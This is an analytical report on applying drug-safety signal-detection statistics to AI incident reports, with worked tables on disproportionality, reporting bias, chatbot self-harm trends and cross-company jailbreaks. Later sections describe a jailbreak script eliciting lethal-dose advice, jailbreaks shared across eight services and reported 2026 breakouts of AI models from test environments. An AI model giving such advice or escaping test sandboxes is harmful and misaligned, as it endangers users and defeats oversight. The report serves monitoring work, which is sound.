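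Software then screens the remaining reports for unusual combinations of drug and reaction, and experts read the cases behind each one. They check whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether it stopped when the patient stopped, and whether something else could explain it. AI investigators could test for a cause more freely than doctors, who can't keep giving a patient a suspect drug to see what happens. An investigator with the nurse script could run it a hundred times on the same model, and again after the developer's fix. The report would have to include the prompt, and the developer would have to keep the old version of the model.

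### The two-by-two table

Drug regulators screen reports with measures of disproportionality, which show whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about other products. Suppose an authority holds 10,000 AI reports, of which 500 concern model X. Label E, "dangerous medical advice", appears on 40 of those 500 and on 190 of the other 9,500.

| | With label E | Without label E | Total |
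|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | a = 40 | b = 460 | 500 |
| All other models | c = 190 | d = 9,310 | 9,500 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Label E appears on 8 per cent of X's reports and 2 per cent of the others, so the PRR is 4. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = ad ÷ bc

Here it is (40 × 9,310) ÷ (460 × 190), or about 4.3. The information component (IC) compares the number of reports with the number one would expect if the product and the event were unrelated:

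IC = log₂(a ÷ expected), where expected = (a + b)(a + c) ÷ (a + b + c + d)

The expected number for X is 500 × 230 ÷ 10,000, or 11.5. X has 40, about 3.5 times as many, which gives an IC of 1.8. An IC of 0 means no excess, and each additional point represents a doubling of the ratio.

Authorities that wanted to compare results would have to agree on the formula as well as the data. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) defines the PRR the other way round, as the product's share of reports with the event divided by its share of reports without it. On the same table, that version gives a PRR of 3.7, while the ROR is 4.3 whichever way it is calculated.

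A PRR of 4 doesn't mean that X gives dangerous advice four times as often as other models. *Adverse event signals associated with targeted therapy plus chemotherapy in colorectal cancer* explains that these methods cannot estimate absolute or relative risk because the database doesn't record how many people were exposed. The ratio can also rise when a product improves. If X's developer fixed the faults behind 300 of its 460 other reports, label E would account for 40 of the remaining 200 reports, and the PRR would rise to 10.

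Another difficulty is that the ratio varies a great deal by chance when counts are small, as *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) warns. If the expected number is 0.001, a single report gives a ratio of 1,000. Bayesian methods deal with this by pulling weakly supported results towards "no excess". One simple version adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number. The ratio of 1,000 then falls to about 3, while X's ratio falls only from 3.5 to 3.4. However, *Gender and age variations in neuropsychiatric adverse events of cetirizine and levocetirizine* notes that Bayesian methods may detect a real signal later. That could be too late for a jailbreak that spreads in a week.

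### How many signals are real

The usual thresholds for the PRR come from *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001), which required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would predict, and a value of 4 or more would occur by chance slightly less than one time in twenty. *Cardiac arrhythmias associated with S1PRMs*, a drug study from August 2026, still describes these thresholds as conventional. Model X easily meets the thresholds, with a chi-squared of about 76.

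Evans and colleagues tested their method on the 15 new drugs with the most reports in Britain's Yellow Card database. It produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. About 70 per cent were already known side effects, which is good evidence that the method finds real side effects. Another 13 per cent probably came from the disease the drug was treating. The remaining 17 per cent, about 82 signals, needed further evaluation.

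An AI authority would find it harder than a drug regulator to sort its signals. Drugs come with official lists of known side effects, so an analyst can quickly set most signals aside. AI models have no equally systematic lists, so at first an official might have to investigate nearly every signal.

A later European test measured how much time screening saves. EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) looked back at side effects that regulators had added to the official information for 191 products between 2003 and 2007. Of these side effects, 405 were medically important.

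| Would screening have found the side effect? | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, earlier than existing methods did | 217 | 53.6% |
| Yes, but later | 79 | 19.6% |
| Not during the study period | 109 | 26.9% |

The early detections came 2.45 years sooner on average, but staff would have had to evaluate 1,561 signals, or 7.2 for each side effect found early. That work seems worthwhile for drugs, which can stay on the market for decades. It might be less worthwhile for AI models, because a developer may replace a model before a pattern emerges. EMA concluded that regulators should use screening in addition to their established methods.

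False alarms also increase with the number of comparisons. EMA's rule required at least three reports and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the PRR that lay entirely above 1. A product with no real excess would still meet these criteria by chance about 2.5 per cent of the time. An authority that checked 50 models against 100 labels would make 5,000 comparisons and could expect up to 125 false signals.

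Some researchers try to limit false signals by accepting a signal only if the PRR, the ROR and two Bayesian methods all agree. *Cardiac arrhythmias associated with S1PRMs* does this, and describes the rule as deliberately conservative. The rule should remove many flukes that come from small counts. But all four methods use the same four numbers from one table, so if companies have reported or labelled their events in a biased way, all four can give the same wrong result.

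### When a developer changes the label

Suppose X's developer files the same 40 events under several labels, such as "jailbreak" and "role-play misuse", and only 12 keep label E. Label E now appears on 2.4 per cent of X's 500 reports. The PRR falls from 4 to 1.2 and chi-squared falls below 1, so the signal disappears even though the model is giving the same advice. At least 20 of the 40 events would have to keep the label for the PRR to reach 2.

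The other 28 events could trigger a separate alarm. If the developer filed them all as "role-play misuse" and no other company used that label, the label would cover 5.6 per cent of X's reports and none of anyone else's, so the PRR would be infinite. An official who investigated would find real events, but might conclude that the problem was unique to X, when only the developer's label for it was.

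An authority could avoid both errors by having a language model relabel every report before the screening, but this would also distort the PRR if the model were more accurate on some companies' reports than on others. If the model detected 90 per cent of the dangerous advice in X's reports but only 45 per cent in other companies' reports, X would have a PRR of 2 even if dangerous advice were equally common in both.

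### A failure that every model shares

Even with perfect labels, disproportionality analysis could miss a pattern that affects every model, because it looks for products that stand out from the rest. If the nurse script worked equally well on every chat assistant, reports of "dangerous medical advice" would rise for all of them and none would stand out.

Suppose ten companies each have a model with 1,000 reports, and all buy the same web search tool from one supplier. For each model, 200 reports involve the tool, and 16 of these are cases of dangerous advice, because the tool sometimes returns text from an unreliable medical site. The other 800 reports also include 16 such cases. An analyst can compare the models with one another, or compare the reports that involve the tool with those that don't.

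| Group | Reports | Dangerous advice | Share | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% | 1 |
| The other nine models | 9,000 | 288 | 3.2% | |
| Reports involving the search tool | 2,000 | 160 | 8% | 4 |
| All other reports | 8,000 | 160 | 2% | |

Every model has a PRR of exactly 1, so comparing the reports by model would reveal no pattern. Comparing the same 10,000 reports by tool gives a PRR of (160 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (160 ÷ 8,000), or 4. An authority could therefore find some cross-model patterns with ordinary drug-safety statistics, as long as the reports name the component.

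If companies mentioned the search tool in only a random half of the reports that involved it, the PRR would still be 3. If they mentioned it in only one report in ten, the PRR would be about 2.6 and the signal would still pass all three thresholds.

A greater danger is that companies name the tool only when they suspect it. Suppose the tool is harmless, so dangerous advice occurs in 2 per cent of reports whether or not the tool was used. If companies named the tool in every case of dangerous advice but in only half of their other reports, its PRR would be 2.2, high enough to cast suspicion on an innocent supplier. A compulsory field for components, which the EU's draft high-risk form lacks, would prevent this.

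An analyst also needs reports that don't involve the component, for comparison. If all 10,000 reports involved the search tool, only a change over time could reveal the fault. Some shared failures can't be traced to a component at all. The nurse script is text that users pass around, so comparing reports by supplier wouldn't find it.

### Missing reports and sudden publicity

Under-reporting distorts disproportionality little if it affects all kinds of event equally. If X's developer sent in only half of its reports, chosen at random, X would have 250 reports, 20 of them with label E. The share would still be 8 per cent and the PRR would still be 4, although the count of E reports would have halved.

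Selective under-reporting weakens the signal more. If the developer withheld half of its label E reports but filed all its others, the PRR would fall to 2.1, barely above the threshold. The developer could also hide the signal by over-reporting. If it filed 1,500 additional reports of trivial faults, label E would appear on 40 of its 2,000 reports, or 2 per cent, the same rate as for everyone else. A cautious legal department that reported every small malfunction would have the same effect without acting in bad faith.

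Publicity can create a false signal. Suppose X is an ordinary model, with label E on 10 of its 500 reports. A newspaper then runs a story about X's medical advice, and 30 readers report old conversations that they would otherwise have ignored. If all 30 reports get label E, the PRR rises from 1 to 3.8.

Publicity about a different product can also hide a real signal, which is called masking. In the original table, X has a PRR of 4. If a story about model Y brought in 1,000 more reports with label E, 11.3 per cent of the reports on other models would have that label, and X's PRR would drop to 0.7. An analyst who noticed the surge could exclude those reports and recover the signal. European drug regulators already exclude reports that come from litigation from some calculations, for much the same reason.

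*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) handles publicity differently. It borrows from disease surveillance and treats incident counts as a noisy signal, from which experts and a statistical model infer what phase a problem has reached. It also uses Google search data to help separate a burst of attention from a real change. This makes sense for databases that depend on the news. It may help less with developers' confidential reports, although a newspaper story could still prompt a developer to search its logs for the reported fault.

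### Products that keep changing

A drug's ingredients usually stay the same for years, but a developer can change an AI model overnight, so reports that name the model without its version may mix faulty and sound versions.

Suppose X's 500 reports cover five versions, with 100 reports on each. Label E appears on 2 per cent of the reports on the first four versions and 8 per cent of those on the newest. Across all five versions, it appears on 16 of the 500 reports, and the PRR is 1.6, too low for a signal. For the newest version alone, the PRR is 4. Screening by version would find the fault, although the signal would rest on only eight reports.

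AI products can change after they are released. *From model failure to system harm*, a review from September 2026, cites an analysis of AI radiology devices in which 44.9 per cent had received software updates. Companies can update chat assistants far more often, and they can change a system prompt or safety filter without changing the model's name. The version field in a report would therefore have to cover the whole product, not just the model. But each version would then have few reports, and the authority would have to either combine reports from different versions or wait for more cases.

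### What AI medical devices have shown so far

Sidhu and colleagues say that the analysis of AI incidents is at an early stage and that most work so far has tried to draw general lessons or reconstruct causes. The analysis of medical device incidents is further ahead because American law has long required manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. These reports go into an FDA database called MAUDE.

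Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 of its reports, from 2010 to 2023, to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and an app that measures blood glucose, accounted for 594 of them. (Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 per cent of the reports, but their counts by type of product put the top four at about 82 per cent.)

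Their counts are detailed enough to calculate a PRR. The glucose app had 42 injuries in 275 reports, or 15.3 per cent. All other AI devices together had 42 injuries in 668 reports, or 6.3 per cent. The PRR is 2.4 and chi-squared is about 19, so the app would count as a signal under Evans and colleagues' thresholds.

But that result depends heavily on the microbe system, which had only 3 injuries in 319 reports. The other devices had 39 injuries in 349 reports, and comparing the app only with them lowers its PRR to 1.4. A laboratory machine that misidentifies bacteria seldom leads directly to an injury report, so it makes a poor comparison for an app that people with diabetes use at home. An authority would have the same problem if it compared a chat assistant with a database full of hiring tools, which hardly ever give medical advice. Drug researchers sometimes restrict the comparison to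 patients with the same disease, as the colorectal cancer study did. An AI authority could likewise compare chat assistants only with one another.

The details of the reports weaken the signal further. Babic and colleagues found that many of the app's malfunction reports described user mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. The database also contained reports of two app users' deaths, but neither report attributed the death to the device. A heart scan filed as an injury involved an analyst's error. All of these could mislead a screening program that used only the reports' categories.

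Many fields were also blank, more often than in reports on other devices:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

These gaps arose even though reporting was mandatory and used a standard form. Manufacturers sometimes asked users for more information and got no reply. Requiring a date on the form also doesn't help when the user can't remember it.

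Some AI failures would never appear in such reports. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80 per cent chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, since a patient with an 80 per cent chance of disease may still be healthy. The fault becomes visible only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the outcomes, so nobody treating a single patient would have a reason to file a report. Babic and colleagues suggest quarterly updates on changes in a device's training data and the conditions in which people use it, which would catch some of these faults.

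Ren and colleagues combined reports on 903 AI devices from two incompatible sources, MAUDE and the European safety notices. To sort both into the same 27 categories of device problem, they translated the American codes with an existing table and had two people code the European notices. The two coders agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80. This is encouraging for efforts to combine AI reports from California and Brussels.

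| Where a device's problems appeared | Devices | Later or already recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |

Only 16 of the 77 devices with a problem on record appeared in both sources, so a regulator with access to only one would have missed much of the evidence. Devices that appeared in both were also the most likely to have been recalled. This doesn't prove that combining the sources would have predicted the recalls, because a European notice may itself announce a recall. And 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source, so no pattern in these reports led to their recalls.

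### Why a common format doesn't guarantee the same answer

Drug researchers have also tested how the choice of database affects a study's results. In *Evaluating the impact of database heterogeneity on observational study results*, Madigan, Ryan and colleagues (2013) used the same method in ten databases to study 53 pairs of a drug and a possible side effect. The databases held patients' health care records, which show who took a drug, so they contained much more information than voluntary reports do.

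| Result across the ten databases | Comparing groups of patients | Comparing each patient with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| From significantly lower risk to significantly higher risk | 11 of 53 (21%) | 19 of 53 (36%) |
| Same direction and same statistical significance | 9 of 53 (17%) | 5 of 53 (9%) |

Depending on the database, the same drug could appear to prevent a condition or to cause it, and outright contradictions were more common than full agreement. An AI authority that has only one company's logs should be wary of assuming that another company's logs would show the same.

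One remedy is to convert every database to a common data model, which stores records in the same tables with the same codes. Researchers can then run identical software on all of them. But the conversion involves choices. *The impact of standardizing the definition of visits* found that two American insurance databases defined a hospital admission differently. Data holders may also convert their records by different rules, so identical columns in two databases can contain different kinds of event.

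Conversion also doesn't remove differences between the patients, doctors and insurers behind the records. *A Systematic Statistical Approach to Evaluating Evidence from Observational Studies* (Madigan, Stang and colleagues, 2013) reviews experiments on five databases that already shared a data model and a vocabulary. The experiments tested seven methods on 399 drug–outcome pairs, some of them real side effects and some not. Disproportionality was among the weakest methods, and often did little better than guessing. The test wasn't quite fair to disproportionality, since its inventors designed it for voluntary reports. But the results suggest that an authority with access to full usage logs should use something better than a PRR. The best methods in these experiments compared the same patients at different times. An AI authority could similarly compare the same customers before and after an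 update.

Researchers met the same problem with vaccines when they measured how often certain conditions normally occur, using records from eight countries in one common data model. The results varied between databases more than Prieto-Alhambra, one of the researchers, had expected, according to a summary by OHDSI, the research network behind the study. He advised taking the normal rate and the rate after vaccination from the same database. An AI authority could likewise compare each company's reports with that company's earlier reports before comparing them with other companies' reports.

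In *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2018) found a way to reduce the disagreement. They compared treatments for depression in four insurance databases that shared a data model. They also asked 52 questions to which they knew the answer was no, such as whether one antidepressant causes more ingrown toenails than another, so any apparent difference revealed a bias in the data. They then added simulated cases to create effects of a known size, and used the errors from both tests to correct their other results.

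The correction raised the share of estimates that were reasonably consistent across the four databases from 58 to 83 per cent. Part of the improvement probably came from wider margins of error, which make it easier for results to agree. Wider margins are appropriate, though, if the original ones were too narrow.

Agreement still didn't guarantee a correct answer. Clinical trials had found that bupropion, an antidepressant, causes fewer sexual problems than several others. Three of the databases showed the opposite, perhaps because doctors prefer to give bupropion to patients who already have such problems. Several AI companies could similarly agree on a wrong answer, for example if they all used the same faulty filter.

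An AI authority could use control questions too, by giving each developer the same test conversations, 100 with dangerous medical advice and 100 without, and recording how many the developer's monitoring flagged. If company A caught 80 of the dangerous ones and company C caught 40, the authority would expect about twice as many reports from A for the same number of failures. It would have to make the test conversations resemble real ones, including failures nobody has seen yet, which is much harder than choosing a condition that antidepressants don't cause.

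## Can reports show a trend when usage is unknown?

Disproportionality analysis does without usage figures because it compares shares of reports, but it can't tell an authority whether a harm is becoming more common. To find that out, the authority has to separate three things that a raw count mixes together:

reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that someone notices and reports

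The number of harms a developer reports can double because twice as many people use its model, because the model causes harm twice as often per use, or because the developer has become twice as good at finding harm, which may be a good sign.

### Two models, three comparisons

Suppose an authority receives 120 reports about model A and 60 about model B.

| | Model A | Model B | B compared with A |
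|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 120 | 60 | Half |
| Users | 600 million | 100 million | |
| Reports per million users | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 times |
| Share of incidents the developer catches | One half | One tenth | |
| Incidents per million users | 0.4 | 6 | 15 times |

A has twice as many reported incidents as B, but B has three times as many per user. Adjusting for detection, with A's developer catching half of incidents and B's catching a tenth, makes B's rate 15 times A's. If the detection rates were swapped, the adjusted incident rates would be 2 for A and 1.2 for B, making A worse.

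An authority will rarely know these detection rates exactly. If it knew only that each developer catches between a tenth and a half of incidents, A's incident rate could be from 0.4 to 2 and B's from 1.2 to 6. The ranges overlap, so the authority couldn't rank the models. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends similar bounds for incident databases and notes that they widen as the unreported share grows.

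The comparison also depends on the unit of exposure. If A's users average 10 conversations a quarter and B's average 100, B has 15 times as many incidents per user but only 1.5 times as many per conversation. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats exposure as part of what an evaluation measures rather than as a correction to make afterwards.

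Differences in detection this large are plausible. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a carmaker whose vehicles transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that waits to hear from owners. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so its crash counts aren't adjusted for either. Public collections of AI failures have a similar problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its counts reflect who publishes and don't estimate how often incidents happen.

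California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report each collision within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared the state's collision reports with incidents the AI Incident Database had collected, mostly from the news. The two monthly series were barely correlated (0.12). When the researchers used each series to judge what phase the problem was in, such as "rare" or "rapidly expanding", the results agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.06).

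The mileage data also changed the apparent trend, which suggests that the incident rate can change while the count stays flat. Incident counts were flat between late 2020 and late 2024, but incidents per million miles fell. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

### How to estimate a trend from public data

Few AI products have anything like a mileage report. Mengesha and colleagues therefore propose a way to estimate trends from whatever is public.

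An analyst starts with a "monitoring question" that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and the period covered. For the nurse script, the question might be, "Each quarter, in how many of the conversations where users ask a chat assistant about medicines does it give a lethal dose?" This sets the denominator, the number of conversations about medicines that quarter, before anyone starts counting.

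The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods, using the best available tier of evidence. Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash filings. Tier 2 combines partial sources, such as a survey and a census. Tier 3 is a plausible range from experts. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than two orders of magnitude, the analyst abstains (tier 4). The number of genuine cases in incident databases sets a minimum for the harm estimate.

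Next, the analyst compares growth in harm with growth in exposure:

change in harm per exposure = (harm in period 2 ÷ harm in period 1) ÷ (exposure in period 2 ÷ exposure in period 1)

A result below 1 means that each use has become less harmful. Together with the exposure trend, it puts the question in one of four categories:

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
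| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

Finally, each estimate gets an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means that, with 95 per cent confidence, the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. The method then draws many random values from these ranges and counts how often each category occurs. Draws in which either trend is nearly flat count as "unclassifiable", and the method shifts more weight to that category when the draws disagree about a trend's direction. The analyst chooses the uncertainty factors by judgement, so the resulting percentages are less objective than they look.

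"Mitigating" doesn't mean that total harm is falling, because use may be growing faster than safety improves. The method also compares only whole periods, so a jailbreak that spread in March and was gone by May would not be visible in the annual total.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' main example concerns conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 involved the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

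The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and twelve for 2025: six individual cases, three safety tests and three accounts of wider problems. The estimated harm count rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two of the wider accounts. One was a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. That seems to describe exposure rather than harm, so the 2025 figure is doubtful even as a minimum.

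The researchers used tier 2 for their main estimate. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. The researchers scaled these figures up to cover other chatbots, using OpenAI's share of web traffic, and took 18 per cent as the US share. This gave 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then assumed that 0.15 per cent of users have a relevant conversation each week, which gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

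To estimate how many went wrong, they assumed that chatbots gave an undesired response in 60 per cent of these conversations until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. The estimated number of harmful conversations therefore rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Because exposure had tripled, harm per conversation fell by about 44 per cent.

The researchers gave both harm estimates an uncertainty factor of 2 and both exposure estimates a factor of 1.5. The result was 58.6 per cent mitigating, 31.6 per cent unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent escalating. They classified the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence.

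### How much of the result comes from OpenAI

The 0.15 per cent figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). If the true share were 0.30 per cent in both years, all four estimates of the number of conversations would double, but neither trend would change, so the conclusion about whether the conversations became safer would be the same.

The fall in harm per conversation comes entirely from the failure shares of 60, 20 and 8 per cent, which the researchers also worked out from OpenAI's figures. These shares are much less reliable. OpenAI tested its models on conversations it had picked because models were likely to fail on them, and it warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The researchers applied these rates to ordinary conversations, and to every company's chatbot.

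OpenAI's post also contains evidence of a smaller improvement. When clinicians compared answers to difficult conversations about self-harm, the October model gave 52 per cent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, an older model. In the automated tests, the failure share fell from 60 to 8 per cent, a drop of 87 per cent. The 52 and 87 per cent figures come from different sets of answers, so both could be right, but the classification depends on which one is used. The last two rows below use the same formula and uncertainty factors with other failure shares.

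| Assumption about failures in 2025 | Harm per conversation | Mitigating | Escalating | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell from 60 to 20 to 8 per cent | Down 44% | 59% | 10% | 32% |
| Fell by 52 per cent in August | Down about 29% | 33% | 12% | 55% |
| Stayed at 60 per cent | No change | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The middle row is based on the generous assumption that the whole improvement arrived two months before the October model. Even so, "unclassifiable" becomes the most likely answer.

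Chatbots probably became safer in these conversations. OpenAI also estimated a 65 per cent fall, in real use, in responses that broke its rules, compared with its August model. But this is one company's assessment of its own product, and OpenAI's share of chatbot users was shrinking. An authority couldn't tell from these figures whether a companion app popular with teenagers had improved.

The researchers could not classify three of their other examples: AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition, and deepfake investment scams. Deliberate misuse is particularly hard to measure because attackers don't report their failed attempts. Shared jailbreaks are probably hard to measure for the same reason.

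### When reporting bias changes

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than levels because a stable bias cancels out. If B's developer catches a tenth of incidents in both years, a doubling of reports per user means that harm per user has doubled. But if it catches a tenth in the first year and a fifth in the second, reports per user will double even if harm per user stays the same.

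Such changes are common in the CyberTipline, the closest thing to a mature reporting system for online harm. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs this US clearinghouse, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from around the world. A 2024 US law required online companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement as well as abuse images. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, reports of trafficking then rose by 323 per cent in a year and reports of enticement by 158 per cent. NCMEC believes the new figures give a more realistic picture of trafficking, which implies that the old ones were much too low.

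A new detector can have an even larger effect. In 2025 the tipline received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI, but more than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training AI. A chart of the total would have suggested a surge in AI-related abuse, when most of the reports came from one company checking its datasets.

OpenAI's reports to the tipline rose about 80-fold between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, an article in *WIRED*. ChatGPT's weekly users had roughly quadrupled, so reports per user rose about 20-fold. OpenAI cited more users, new features that let people upload images, and more capacity to review reports, but did not say how much each had contributed.

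News coverage can also change what gets recorded. In the self-harm example, the OECD monitor's matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, while the individual cases behind them rose only from 1 to 3.

A change in reporting rules can make even good data hard to compare over time. Mengesha and colleagues' strongest result concerns self-driving cars, for which NHTSA recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4, and the method gave "mitigating" a weight of 91 per cent. But NHTSA relaxed its reporting rules on 16 June 2025. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a company no longer has to report a crash in which another vehicle hits its self-driving car and causes less than $1,000 of damage, if nothing more serious happens.

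The new rules probably don't explain the whole fall. At the 2024 rate, there would have been about 1,760 crashes in 2025, so the rule change would have had to remove about 740 reports in half a year to explain it all. The mileage estimate is also weak, because the researchers calculated it partly from Waymo's share of crash reports. A cautious analyst would compare only periods under the same rules.

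An authority could make breaks like these less damaging by asking developers to run the old and new detectors on the same conversations for a few weeks. If the new one flags twice as many, the authority can adjust the earlier figures after checking how many of the extra flags are false.

### What developers publish and could publish

Developers publish usage figures mainly for customers and investors, and in units that don't match. OpenAI counts the people who use ChatGPT each week. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million, and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports that the figure had passed 1.2 billion by December. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing counts customers by how much they spend. Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) reports that 11,900 of them spend more than $100,000.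 No one could use these figures to compare harm rates, since one Anthropic customer may be a company with thousands of employees.

Harm counts usually appear without usage figures. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline for January to June 2026, up 69 per cent from 75,027 a year earlier. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled over the same period, so reports per user probably fell. But readers have to find the user numbers elsewhere, and several reports may concern the same person or image.

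*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compared an index of AI usage with an index of incidents and found that usage was rising substantially faster. But this public data is weak evidence of a trend, because it covered only three annual data points and the incident index mixed near misses with actual harm.

Developers could supply better figures without exposing anyone's conversations. An authority would need the number of conversations per quarter for each product version, the share on broad subjects such as medicine, and the share that the developer monitors. These figures are aggregates, and the authority could merge or withhold groups so small that someone might recognise a user. OpenAI has already published similar estimates on a sensitive subject, including one that 0.05 per cent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

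Trade secrets are a more serious objection, because competitors would want to know how many medical conversations a company handles. But the authority doesn't need the actual number to calculate a trend. Company A could set its first quarter's usage at 100 and report the second quarter's as 140. Its confirmed jailbreaks rose from 31 to 40, so the authority could work out that confirmed jailbreaks per use fell by about 8 per cent, without learning how many users A has. It would still need A's detection record to know whether the fall was real.

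Comparing A with B requires actual numbers, which the companies could give the authority in confidence. NHTSA handles crash reports similarly. It publishes them without personal details and lets companies ask it to withhold the description of the crash, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the version of the driving system. An AI authority could copy most of this, but it should let its own analysts see the version. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a new model is safer or its incidents are just reported less often.

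## Can shared jailbreaks be recognised across companies?

A shared jailbreak is one that works on models from several companies. An authority can find one without usage figures, but it has to recognise that reports from different companies describe the same jailbreak. The statistical methods used in drug safety are little help, because a failure that affects every model makes none of them stand out. There may also be no reports to match, since companies often aren't legally required to report a jailbreak that harms nobody.

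### Two jailbreaks and eight services

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has collected reports of software flaws and arranged fixes with the affected companies since 1988. On 25 April 2025 it published a note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, about two jailbreaks that outside researchers had reported. The first jailbreak worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's assistant. The second worked on all of these except Meta AI. Both needed almost no rewording from one service to the next.

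| Company | Notified | Days before publication | Status for the first jailbreak | Status for the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not Affected | Unknown |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Unknown | Unknown |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | No entry | | | |

The CERT/CC note lists DeepSeek among the affected services, but DeepSeek's entry reads "Not Affected". The company had replied on 27 March that this was "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". It did not deny that the jailbreak worked. CERT/CC was recording whether the safety rules failed, while DeepSeek was classifying the type of flaw.

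The note records that CERT/CC had received no statement from the other six companies. This is odd, because it also says that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and changed their services. Some of the six may have replied informally. Either way, an official who relied on the companies' entries would have found one apparent denial and six entries with no statement.

The machine-readable version is less informative because CERT/CC supports only two statuses in it, affected and not affected, so the six "Unknown" companies have no status there. DeepSeek is the only company with a status, and it is listed as not affected. A program that read only the status fields would find no affected companies, although the text of the same file names eight affected services.

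Outsiders found this pattern because they could try the same words on every service, whereas each company normally sees only its own logs. The note is good evidence that the jailbreaks worked on different companies' services, but it gives no success rates or model versions, so it can't show which service was most vulnerable or when anyone fixed the problem. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports one researcher's claim that Claude was still vulnerable to the first jailbreak shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, although the company had marked his report as resolved. The article gives only his side, but an authority with the prompt could check his claim in minutes.

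Something similar happened with several of the 2026 breakouts from test environments, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed one after another over seven weeks. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular, a testing firm that all four used, then confirmed that the breaches were part of the same issue. It had told the companies in late July. The four announcements had made the breaches look unrelated until a firm that had worked with all four companies confirmed the connection.

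### Why reports stay with one company

Few people who find a jailbreak will take it to a coordinator, as the two researchers did. In 2025, MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* quoted Shayne Longpre, an MIT researcher, as saying that some people post jailbreaks on social media, others tell only one company even though the flaw might affect many, and some keep quiet because they fear the consequences.

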